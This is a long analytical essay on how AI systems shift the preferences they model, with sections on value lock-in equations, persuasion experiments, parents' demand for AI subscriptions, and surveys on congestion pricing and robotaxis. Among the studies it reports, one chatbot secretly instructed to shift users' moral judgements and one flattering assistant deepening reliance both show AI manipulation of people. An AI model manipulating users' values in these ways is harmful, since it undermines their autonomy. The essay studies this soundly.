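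Some of the evidence Trivedi and colleagues collect fits their claim well. Websites adapt to each change in how search engines rank pages, which makes the ranking signals less informative. Smart devices on an electricity grid may all respond to the same price signal and then all withdraw when the price spikes, much like the predictions that swung around 50 percent. Two other examples, which they also present as signs of self-undermining, seem to show the opposite. People who habitually use satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, so they need navigation more. Writers who see suggested phrases tend to adopt them, which makes their text easier to predict. These systems may harm their users, but by the definition above they are closer to self-confirming.

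A developer therefore needs to know the direction of the response as well as its strength. Hermits weaken the pattern a model relies on, so the developer will see the errors grow, while trackers strengthen it and the errors shrink. Trivedi and colleagues' wider argument covers both cases, because they also warn that a powerful system can push a society from one self-sustaining pattern of behaviour into a worse one. This could happen with the two stable outcomes for thank-you notes.

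### Whether developers can model the response

An obvious objection is that if people adapt to an AI system, its designers should include that adaptation in their model. This would still be a prediction problem, though a harder one, and more capable systems could presumably handle it better. Trivedi and colleagues give two replies, and think either would be enough to answer the objection.

Their first reply concerns what anyone can know. No historical data describe how people respond to a system that has never existed. People who know that a system is predicting them may react to the prediction, so modelling them becomes part of the interaction being modelled. There are also too many people, institutions and algorithms to model in full, and the usual shortcut of treating them as fixed repeats the original mistake. They use financial markets to argue that greater capability would not solve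 this. Decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range market forecasts, because traders act on any pattern worth exploiting. They add that modelling people who are modelling the system leads to an endless regress, which the designer has to cut off somewhere.

Perdomo's theorem weakens part of this reply. The algorithms he relies on keep their predictions accurate over time even against an opponent who sees each one before choosing the outcome, so people's reactions alone do not prevent accurate prediction. The regress does not arise either, because the forecaster only records outcomes and never has to model anyone's reasoning. Financial markets are also a weaker counterexample than they seem, because a forecaster who said every day that a share had a 50 percent chance of rising might be perfectly calibrated and still be no help to a trader. Trivedi and colleagues are therefore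 right that useful foresight may not be possible, even though Perdomo proves that this kind of accuracy always is.

Their point about novelty still holds, because Perdomo's forecaster learns from people's responses to its own predictions and so cannot run on data from before release. The developer has to deploy something and observe how people respond, perhaps through intervention tests during a gradual rollout. The first few users' responses may differ from those seen once most people have joined.

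The theorem also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's characteristics and the prediction made about them, through a fixed rule. Medical predictions might meet this condition. Cover letters do not, because an employer's opinion of a tailored letter depends on what the assistant does for the other applicants. Social norms also fail the condition, almost by definition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* describes a related result in which common learning algorithms reach a randomised form of stability, but the developer may have to deploy a great many models first, and society would have to live through each deployment.

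In their second reply, Trivedi and colleagues argue that even an AI that could foresee every response would lack the right to act on its predictions alone. Open societies let people contest important decisions and demand reasons for them, and no single objective should settle their members' disagreements about values. If people's wants depend partly on the system, then a system that satisfies those wants is also shaping them.

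No theorem about accuracy refutes this reply, and the existence of several stable models strengthens it. In the office with the thank-you notes, a model that predicts 10 percent and one that predicts 90 percent are equally accurate, so a developer who picks one is choosing the office's customs for the staff. The reply limits what developers may do with a model of people's responses, but it gives little reason not to build one. Staff could use the same model to see where each choice would lead and then decide for themselves.

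Trivedi and colleagues' own proposals depend on some modelling of this kind. They want developers to evaluate AI systems among "adaptive counterparties", such as simulated populations that change their behaviour in response, or volunteers who return for several sessions. They accept that any workable evaluation has to stop the regress at some point, and that its value depends on whether the simulated people respond as real ones would.

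## Checking whether the AI is holding preferences in place

Suppose an AI assistant learns from some office workers' old messages that they like formal emails. It drafts all their emails formally, while the people they write to gradually become more casual. Years later, the workers still pick the formal draft, and the preference model still predicts their picks. The developer can't tell from its records whether the workers simply like formality or would have become more casual too if they hadn't spent every day reading and sending formal drafts.

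A preference is settled if people would keep it under present conditions without the AI's influence, and held in place if they would give it up. How well the model fits doesn't show which kind a preference is, even when the model is performatively stable.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model which is well calibrated both before and after its release is useless for treatment decisions, because it changed nothing in the data. Similarly, a developer can conclude from unchanged choices that the AI has had no influence, but only if those choices would have stayed the same without it. When society is changing, the AI may be the reason that choices have not changed.

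### A model of users, assistants and a changing society

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models how this could happen. For each user, the model tracks the user's current values $V$, the assistant's running estimate of those values $M$, and the "environment" $E$, which is the set of values that would serve the user best under present conditions. The simulations use 60 dimensions of value, but a single scale of formality is enough to follow the argument.

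At every time step the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + r\,(V_t - M_t)$$

With an update rate $r$ of 0.05, it closes 5 percent of the gap each time. The estimate is therefore an average of the user's past in which recent behaviour counts most. The user changes too:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \underbrace{a(M_t - V_t)}_{\text{assistant}} + \underbrace{w(E_t - V_t)}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{c(\bar{V}_t - V_t)}_{\text{neighbours}} + \text{noise}$$

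The assistant pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $a$. The user learns from experience at rate $w$, for example when a client seems put off by a stiff email. Neighbours pull the user towards their average values, $\bar{V}$, with strength $c$, and the noise represents people trying things out. The environment either drifts steadily or jumps suddenly.

Tomašev and colleagues call $a$ "alignment strength", and acknowledge that this is not what alignment usually means. $a$ combines how closely the assistant's conversation follows its estimate of the user with how much that conversation sways the user. In the equations, $a$ is simply the AI's influence. In the model, the assistant carries out requests faithfully whatever the value of $a$, so their warnings about strong alignment do not apply to an assistant that does what people ask without affecting what they want.

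### How far behind the users fall

Leave out the neighbours and the noise, and let the environment move at a steady speed $v$. After a while the user and the estimate move at that speed too, with constant distances between them. The estimate moves by $r(V-M)$ per step, and this has to equal $v$, so $V - M = v/r$. The user moves by $w(E-V) - a(V-M)$, which also has to equal $v$. Putting the first result into the second gives

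$$w(E-V) = v + \frac{av}{r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{r}\right)$$

When $v = 0.01$, $w = 0.1$, $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.05$, the estimate trails the user by 0.2, so the assistant pulls the user back by 0.06 at every step. To still advance by 0.01 per step, the user needs a push of 0.07 from the environment, which requires a gap of 0.7. That gap puts the user's values 70 steps out of date. Without the assistant, the gap would be 0.1, or 10 steps.

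The paper's own derivation uses continuous time. Tomašev and colleagues measure $V$ and $M$ relative to the moving environment and solve for the point where neither distance changes. They get $(a+r)v/(rw)$, which is the same expression rearranged and again gives 0.7.

The distance between the user and the estimate, $v/r$, does not contain $a$ at all:

| Assistant's pull, $a$ | User's lag behind the environment | Steps out of date | Error in the assistant's estimate |
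|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 130 | 0.2 |

A developer who monitors only the estimate's fit would see the same error in every row. Updating faster, by raising $r$ to 0.3, cuts the lag from 0.7 to 0.2, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could cause oscillations in practice.

Neighbours don't change the average result if everyone faces the same environment, because their pulls on one another cancel out. They matter when groups need different values. For example, if two groups would do best at +1 and −1, and neighbours pull as strongly as experience does, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. In a static world like this, the assistants' estimates eventually catch up and the assistants stop pulling on users. If the company has also built in fixed values of its own, however, the pull never disappears,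 because those values keep drawing every user towards the same point.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that if the environment jumps once and then stays put, the user always catches up eventually, for any positive settings. But with the numbers above, closing 90 percent of the gap takes about 180 steps with the assistant, compared with 22 without it. They call this outcome value lock-in, meaning that outdated values become entrenched, though in the basic model the entrenchment is long rather than permanent.

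The simulations put 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant, through 10,000 steps of gradual change. The stronger the assistants' pull, the further users fell behind and the less they benefited. In a shorter run with one extreme jump, a population with $a = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $a = 0.5$ stayed far behind. Recovery times rose sharply when $a$ was above 0.25 and $r$ was below 0.1. The simulations use the same equations, so they illustrate the assumptions but are not independent evidence for them.

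### When users and assistants agree and both fall behind

One might expect people to abandon an assistant that was holding them back. In the model they abandon it only if it misjudges them. The probability that a user relies on it for a task is

$$P = e^{-\gamma (V-M)^2}$$

With the paper's default $\gamma = 5$ and an error of 0.2, users rely on the assistant 82 percent of the time, however strongly it pulls. Their benefit depends on how well their own values, or the assistant's estimate when they delegate, match the environment. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers that benefit from 0.86 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match, but doesn't change how much they use the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it may keep users from noticing the estimate's errors. If flattery hid 90 percent of the squared error, reliance would rise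 to 98 percent.

The lag also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what the user takes to be present conditions is the assistant's estimate, the lag rises from 0.7 to 1.6, while the error in the estimate stays at 0.2.

Society can slow down as well, because its institutions respond to the people in it. Tomašev and colleagues add a pull of strength $h$ from the population's average values on the environment, whose speed becomes

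$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{h}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{r}\right)}$$

With $h = 0.05$ and the other numbers as before, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.3 reduces the speed of social change from 0.0067 to 0.0022 per step. They call this double stagnation. The error in the assistant's estimate is the speed divided by $r$, so it falls from 0.13 to 0.04. Anyone monitoring fit would see the preference model improve as the AI's influence grows, but the improvement comes from the AI slowing down social change.

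These results assume an assistant that can only hold people back. It has information only about its user's past, so it never mentions that clients now prefer casual emails, and it never does a task better than the user could. Given those assumptions, it is unsurprising that more influence always makes users worse off. A real assistant could also help people learn about new conditions, which would raise $w$. In the example, it would have to raise $w$ sevenfold to offset its own drag.

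The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever its user falls behind:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\eta\, a\,(V-E)^2 + k\,(a_0 - a)$$

The first term shrinks $a$ faster when the user's lag is larger, and the second returns it to its usual level $a_0$ once the user has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden change, a constant pull of 0.8 kept the user near the old values, while the adaptive version let the user move away. Weakening the pull was not enough, because the estimate stayed near the old values and later drew the user back, so they also raise the update rate $r$ while the lag is large.

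The formula is hard to apply because it depends on $V - E$, which nobody can observe. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on proxies. A designer with a good measure of $E$ could also just tell the user what had changed. The remedy also assumes that the environment is moving in a direction worth following, but an attachment to older values might protect people in a society that was dismantling their rights. The equations cannot determine which changes in preference are legitimate.

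### When the model narrows the choice

If people can choose only among the outputs an AI still produces, its preference model can keep looking accurate without the AI influencing anyone's values. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a training loop with two selection steps. A company picks the outputs it likes from a model and trains the next model on them. The public then shares or upvotes some of the new model's outputs, and these join the training data. Both the company and the public have fixed preferences and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

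Suppose 75 percent of comparisons favour a tailored letter over a generic one, for the company and the public alike. Each selection from a large pool then multiplies the odds of a tailored letter by 3. If the company's and the public's selections both carry over in full, a pool that starts half tailored and half generic is 90 percent tailored after one round and 99.9 percent after three. Generic letters almost disappear from the pool, even though they won a quarter of the original comparisons.

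Falahati and colleagues prove that if the company and the public have the same favourites, only those survive. If they share some favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the company's favourites survive and the public can only influence which of them. They also prove an impossibility theorem for every case in which the two sets of favourites differ. No process of this kind can do all of the following:

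- keep some of the outputs that only the company likes best and some that only the public does
- give both sides equal influence
- reach the same result from any starting mix of outputs

The company's advantage depends on the assumption that each new model reproduces the company's selection exactly. If both selections carried over, as in the loop with the letters, the side with the stronger preference would win regardless of who picked first. An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is also hard to interpret. The company and the public wanted sentences of different lengths, and the output settled at around four words. Falahati and colleagues give the company's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second range fits the theorem.

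The general point about shrinking variety doesn't depend on these details. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the analysis to several interacting models and finds that stronger selection does not necessarily bring a model closer to people's preferences. So if the office workers' assistant stopped offering casual emails long ago, their thousands of recorded choices of formal ones reveal little about what they prefer.

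### Evidence that AI pulls on people's values

There is good evidence that a conversation with an AI can change someone's opinion, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In that study, chatbots argued for positions on British policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI had moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation, and 1.9 points of that remained. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable by then. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

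*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would remain after ten months, so the 14 percent that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different AI systems.

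An assistant that people use every day could hold their preferences in place even if the effect of each conversation fades. If each conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40 percent of the shift survived for a month, one conversation a month would eventually keep that person between 7 and 17 points from where they started. This assumes that repeated effects add up, which neither experiment tested.

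Moral judgements can shift as well. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were and then discuss them with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to push each rating towards the middle of a nine-point scale. The average rating of acts that people had considered minor rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for more serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out, but their sample is small.

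All these chatbots had instructions to move people to a new position. Tomašev and colleagues assume a pull back towards the person's earlier values, for which there is much less evidence. The closest finding is in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where people tried to work out a rule behind some numbers with help from a chatbot. With a standard GPT model and no special instructions, their confidence in their own hypothesis rose by an average of 5.4 points over the session. Greater confidence would presumably make people slower to change their minds, but the experiment did not test whether it does so after the world has changed.

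The assumed link between fit and influence is also doubtful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and some had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. If the finding about repeated use holds more widely, an assistant with a poor estimate of its user could still have plenty of influence, and making it less personal would do little to reduce that influence.

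Using an AI can make people more likely to choose it later, even if they didn't want it at first. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then got one or the other at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it the next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat the later choices as proof that people had always wanted AI support.

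The evidence on whole populations is mostly theory, plus one suggestive set of records. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice. With 100 users, the group locks onto a false belief once the AI's trust in each user multiplied by each user's trust in the AI exceeds 0.01. Qiu and colleagues also studied a year of conversations with ChatGPT models. After each of three version changes, the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages took a downward turn. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and other events around the time of the version changes could explain the downturns.

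An assistant could therefore plausibly keep people's values where they were, but this is unproven. The most useful number would be the ratio $a/r$, which determines by how much the assistant multiplies the lag, but these experiments don't provide it.

### Signs of a preference held in place

A developer can look for differences that the model's fit would not reveal:

| What the developer does | If the preference is settled | If the AI is holding it in place |
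|---|---|---|
| Compares users with similar people who don't use the assistant | Both groups prefer the same things | Non-users have moved with conditions and users have not |
| Turns off personal memory for a random group of users | Their choices stay the same | Their choices drift the way society has moved |
| Offers options that the assistant had stopped producing | People try them and go back | Many people keep choosing them |
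| Follows users who have just departed from a habit | They return to it with or without the assistant | They return mainly after using the assistant |

The third check could be as simple as showing the office workers a casual draft next to the formal one for a few weeks. Showing the casual draft only once would mostly measure their surprise.

The second check can miss a preference that the AI shaped. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American X users to spend about seven weeks with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists,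 and they kept following them after it was turned off.

A developer who ran only the second half of that experiment would have concluded that the algorithm had no influence. Turning off an assistant's memory could miss the assistant's influence in the same way if users had already filled their templates, contacts and routines with its suggestions. It also helps to study people who are just starting to use the assistant and compare them with a randomly chosen group who start later. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, and the University of St.Gallen suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. A short trial that finds no change is therefore better evidence about opinions than about fundamental preferences.

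The comparison with non-users also has a weakness, because non-users live among users. If most of an office writes formally with the assistant's help, the few who write their own emails will probably stay formal too, and the two groups will look alike. The developer would then need to compare the office with similar ones where hardly anyone uses the assistant.

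## Asking people what they would want under conditions that do not yet exist

Before release, no one has lived with the AI system, so a developer can only describe the new conditions and ask people what they would choose. Their answers are less reliable than real choices, but the developer can vary the state of society, $s$, between questions, which ordinary comparison data don't allow, and so estimate how the score $r(x,y;s)$ depends on $s$.

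### A procedure for use before release

Suppose a company plans to sell an AI study assistant for teenagers, and its preference model comes from a time when few students had one. The developer could proceed in four steps:

1. Choose the conditions. From everything that wide use might change, keep the few that could plausibly reverse a choice, such as the share of classmates who have an assistant, or whether teachers set harder homework because of it.
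2. Write scenarios at several levels of each condition. For classmates, these might be 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. With only two levels, the developer would miss any jump or bend between them.
3. Ask for the same choice at every level, with real money at stake if possible.
4. Ask what should hold for everyone, for example whether the respondent would prefer that no student had an assistant.

Three conditions with four levels each make 64 combinations, which is too many for one person to answer. The developer can vary one condition at a time for most people and give the rest a few combinations, to check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Some respondents should see only one level, because a person who reads all four can guess which answer the researcher expects. The developer should also state in each scenario what stays the same. Otherwise a parent who reads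 that 80 percent of teenagers use an assistant may assume it has become cheaper or better.

### What parents would pay for a teenager's AI subscription

Three of the economists behind the TikTok and Instagram experiments later used such scenarios to study AI in education. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 993 American parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the spring of 2025. Each parent stated the most they would give up for a three-month Claude Pro subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork.

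One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money. A computer would draw a random sum for that parent, who would get the subscription if their stated value was higher than the sum and the money if it wasn't. As in the TikTok and Instagram experiments, parents did best by stating their true value. If a parent who values the subscription at $25 says $40 and the computer draws $30, she gets the subscription when she would rather have had the $30. If she says $10 and it draws $20, she gets the $20 when she would rather have had the subscription. Half of the parents failed a question about how this worked, and the economists excluded them.

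Parents gave four values, one each for situations in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. The economists told them that the prize would depend on the scenario closest to the true share, which a survey would determine. Parents didn't know that share and thought each of the four fairly likely, so they had a reason to take every answer seriously. The share turned out to be above 70 percent in every region the survey covered except South Dakota, so the prize nearly always depended on the 80 percent answer.

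A developer who asks before release has the opposite problem, because respondents may know that only the low levels of use are real and the high ones are hypothetical. The developer could get around this by awarding the prizes a year or two later, according to how many people use the system by then.

The parents' average value rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in peer use. The fitted line rises from about $17 when 20 percent of other teenagers use AI to about $28 when 80 percent do, an increase of more than 60 percent.

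The journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), adds a check in which 186 parents saw only one scenario each. The averages were $17.98 at 20 percent and $26.02 at 80 percent. This $8 gap is smaller than the $11 gap in the main experiment, so answering four questions in a row may have exaggerated the effect somewhat, though the sample is too small to be sure.

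### When people buy what they would rather nobody had

All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. A randomly chosen half also read a warning that high school students with a semester's access to GPT had scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it. The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on test scores by about 16 percentage points, from a gain to a loss. But it lowered the average value parents placed on the subscription by only 36 cents, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

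The economists also asked whether parents would prefer a ban on AI tools for all students, so that everyone learned as before. The share who said yes was 44 percent without the warning and 57 percent with it.

Of the 993 parents, 458 wanted such a ban yet let their own teenager use AI. When asked why, about a fifth of these 458 parents mentioned keeping up with other students or something similar, which was the most common kind of answer. Many gave other reasons, such as having no control over what their child did.

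Bursztyn and colleagues explain the conflict with a model in which a parent cares about the child's standing among classmates now and the child's skills later. In simplified form,

$$\text{willingness to pay} = G(X) - L$$

where $G(X)$ is the short-run gain from having AI when a share $X$ of other students have it, and $L$ is the long-run loss of skill. In this invented example the subscription costs $20, and a world without AI counts as zero:

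| | 20% of other students use AI | 80% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Child's standing without AI | −$10 | −$40 |
| Child's standing with AI | $25 | $10 |
| Short-run gain, $G$ | $35 | $50 |
| Long-run loss, $L$ | $25 | $25 |
| Willingness to pay | $10 | $25 |
| Parent's decision | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| Result, compared with a world without AI | −$10 | −$35 |

At 80 percent the parent buys, because buying is worth −$35 to them and going without is worth −$40. The same parent would pay up to $35 for a world in which no student had AI.

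In this version, though, a warning that raised $L$ by $5 would also lower willingness to pay by $5, so competition alone does not explain why the warning had so little effect. The full model allows for an offsetting effect. If skills are worth more when other people have them too, and AI erodes everyone's skills, a child loses less by letting their own decline. Probably few parents reasoned this way.

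A second experiment repeated the first with 999 parents but left out the sentence about better writing. This time the warning reduced the average value by $4.22, or almost a fifth, and the increase per ten points of peer use fell from $2.09 to $1.41. This suggests a simpler explanation, that parents ignored the warning mainly when they had just read about a benefit. The journal version also reports that a stronger warning, based on a policy report, lowered demand. In all these experiments, parents who had read a warning still offered more when more of the other teenagers used AI.

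### Social pressure or a sign of quality

Parents might pay more at 80 percent because they fear that their child will fall behind, or because they take other families' choices as evidence that the product is good. The difference matters to a developer because high demand would be a reason to think that people are better off with the product if parents are learning about its quality, but much weaker evidence if they are under pressure. Parents who are learning about quality could also learn the same thing from accurate information about the product.

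The economists reasoned that if parents inferred the product's quality from how many people used it, they would rate it higher and be less keen on a ban when more people used it. In one follow-up, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was two percentage points higher in the 80 percent group. In another, 674 parents read that about 40 or about 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI, figures drawn from samples of earlier survey responses. Those who read the higher figure rated Claude Pro 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale and were three percentage points less likely to support a ban. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor did those parents consider AI literacy significantly more important for their child's future.

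This is reasonable evidence that learning about quality was not the main cause. It does not rule out that explanation, although Bursztyn and colleagues suggest it does. The second follow-up changed parents' beliefs about peer use by only 15 percentage points, while the original scenarios covered a range of 60. The data are compatible with an effect on perceived quality of up to about half a point, which would be about two points over the full range if the effect grew in proportion.

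### What a model fitted at 20 percent would get wrong

The published regression is enough to work out roughly how a preference model would fail. If $X$ is the percentage of other teenagers who use AI, the average parent's value is about $13.7 + 0.183X$ dollars. Individual answers vary around that line by about $18. With a logistic curve for this variation, the share of parents who would choose the subscription over $23 in cash is

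$$P(X) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{13.7 + 0.183X - 23}{10}\right)$$

This gives 36 percent at $X=20$ and 63 percent at $X=80$. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices at 20 percent learns a score gap of −0.56 and predicts 36 percent at every level of $X$. When 80 percent of teenagers use AI, its prediction is 27 points too low, and it recommends the cash even though most parents want the subscription. A developer with answers at all four levels could include $X$ in the model and would know that most parents prefer the subscription once $X$ passes about 51 percent.

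The same formula can serve as a rough response map. Suppose that using AI meant buying this subscription at $23. The share of buyers would then settle where $P(X)$ equals $X$, at about half of all families. The slope of the curve there is 0.46, so each family that buys brings in others, but not enough to start a cascade. An advertising campaign that directly persuaded 5 percent of families would eventually raise the share of buyers by about 9 percentage points.

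Including $X$ corrects the predictions but does not settle what the company should do. An assistant advising one family at 80 percent should probably recommend the subscription if the parent wants it, since the family cannot change what others do. The question about a ban is more relevant to a company deciding what to sell to everyone, or a school deciding what to allow, because they can influence what other families do. If the company looks only at individual choices, it could put its customers in the same kind of trap as TikTok's users, because each sale adds to the pressure on the remaining families.

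The company might find a product that causes less conflict. In another follow-up, 202 parents considered an AI tutor that guides students through problems and an app that solves maths problems for them. Peer use raised demand for both by similar amounts, but 56 percent of parents supported banning the app, while 39 percent supported banning the tutor.

Answers about what should apply to everyone also have weaknesses. The parents had no money at stake and could choose only between a total ban and no ban. The question also assumed that everyone would obey. According to a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, roughly one in four 14- and 15-year-olds in Australia complied with a recent ban on social media. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers considered it worthwhile. A developer who asks about a rule should also ask whether people would follow it if few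 others did.

### How well Stockholm's drivers foresaw their own opinions

Scenarios are useful only if people can tell what they would want in them. Stockholm provides some evidence, because researchers surveyed its residents before and after the city began charging drivers to enter or leave the centre. The charge started as a trial in January 2006, voters narrowly approved it that September, and it became permanent in 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares surveys that asked how people would vote on it:

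| Year | Stage | Support, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial announced | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Permanent charge in place | 65% |
| 2011 | Five years after the trial | 68% |

Anyone who had used the 2005 survey to decide what the city wanted would have cancelled a policy that two-thirds of residents later supported.

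People were not much better at predicting their own behaviour. Before the trial, their answers about how much less they would drive implied a 5 to 10 percent drop in car trips across the boundary, but private trips fell by about 30 percent. Even with the charge in place, three-quarters of car owners believed they had not changed how often they crossed. A standard transport model did far better, forecasting a 16 percent drop in total traffic against an actual drop of 20 percent. Its designers had used the trips people already made to estimate how they trade time against money, and that trade-off evidently still held under the charge. When a choice depends on a stable trade-off like this, a developer may learn more from past choices and a good model than from asking people what they will do.

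People also misremembered their earlier views. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, but in a 2007 survey only 13 percent said they had become more positive during 2006. A developer who waits until after release to ask users whether their preferences have changed will therefore probably underestimate the change. The only safe way to measure it is to ask the same question before and after release.

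Why opinion changed is less clear. Seeing traffic improve does not seem to fully explain it, because residents' belief in the charge's benefits rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back by 2010. Support grew even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, and among those who paid it often it rose from 15 percent at its lowest to 53 percent in 2011. Eliasson considers other explanations. People may have come to see the charge as an environmental measure instead of a tax. They may also have disliked change in either direction, like the colleagues with the AI note-taker, in which case the later majority is no better a guide than the earlier one to whether the charge was a good idea. News coverage also became much more favourable, and Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009), in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*,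 found that it changed at the same time as public opinion.

New York's toll on driving into Manhattan produced a more uneven shift in opinion. In March, two months after the toll began, Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that support was rising. In June, Siena College (2025) found that voters statewide still favoured ending it, 44 to 37 percent, although more city voters wanted to keep it than end it.

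Respondents to the Stockholm surveys said how they would vote, based on the opinion they had that day. Nobody asked them to suppose that the charge had been running for two years, that traffic had dropped by a fifth, and that they had to decide whether to keep it, so the surveys do not show that scenarios fail. A developer can write that kind of question about an AI system, put it to people before release, and later compare their answers with what they think once the system is in use.

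### Opinion in cities that gained robotaxis

Driverless taxis allow a similar comparison for an AI product. The best before-and-after figures are in GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), which reports two polls that asked San Francisco voters whether to allow driverless vehicles to carry passengers in the city. Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, and opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent.

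Robotaxis were already on the city's streets when the first poll was taken, so it does not measure opinion before they arrived. The size of the majority also depends on how the question is asked. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, republished by Mass Transit, let voters say they had mixed feelings. In that poll, 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 39 percent had mixed feelings and 18 percent reacted negatively.

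Most other surveys compare different people at one time. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a survey in which 52 percent of people in areas served by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, thought the cars should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40 percent of those who had taken a ride would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't. In the San Francisco Bay Area, *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) found that 82 percent of passengers trusted the cars to be safe, as did 43 to 45 percent of people who had only encountered them on the road. The national figure was 13 percent.

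All of this fits equally well with experience winning people over, with enthusiasts being the first to ride, and with Waymo launching in places that were already friendly to new technology. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo was already operating, USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that only 9 percent of residents considered the cars safe from accidents, fewer than for any other form of transport. Only 5 percent had used one in the past year, so seeing the cars on the road may not be enough to win people over.

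Experience may also change some preferences but not others. A UT Austin survey found that people who had ridden in a driverless vehicle were about three times as likely as others to support public investment in the technology, but equally likely to want manual control and community oversight. If surveys of the same people over time gave the same result, a developer could rely more on people's wish for oversight than on their current level of trust. Liking a product and being willing to use it can also change in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company had worsened while more of them would consider using it.

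Denver could soon provide a better test. In August 2026, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that residents weren't ready for Waymo, which planned to open its service there to the public by the end of the year. A pollster could ask the same people the same questions a year later. In London, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people feel uncomfortable about these cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. It would be useful to ask Londoners how comfortable they would feel if the cars became that safe, and to ask how comfortable they actually feel if that happens.

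### Simulated respondents

Asking thousands of people about dozens of scenarios is expensive, so a developer may want to ask a language model instead. In the usual method, called silicon sampling, the developer gives the model a description such as "female, in her thirties", has it answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this with many other descriptions.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two large American surveys. Earlier evaluations mostly compared answers one question at a time, but Kumagae and Kaneko treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. They divided the distance for the worst-covered respondents by the corresponding distance among real people, so a score of 1 means the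 simulation is as good as a second sample of humans.

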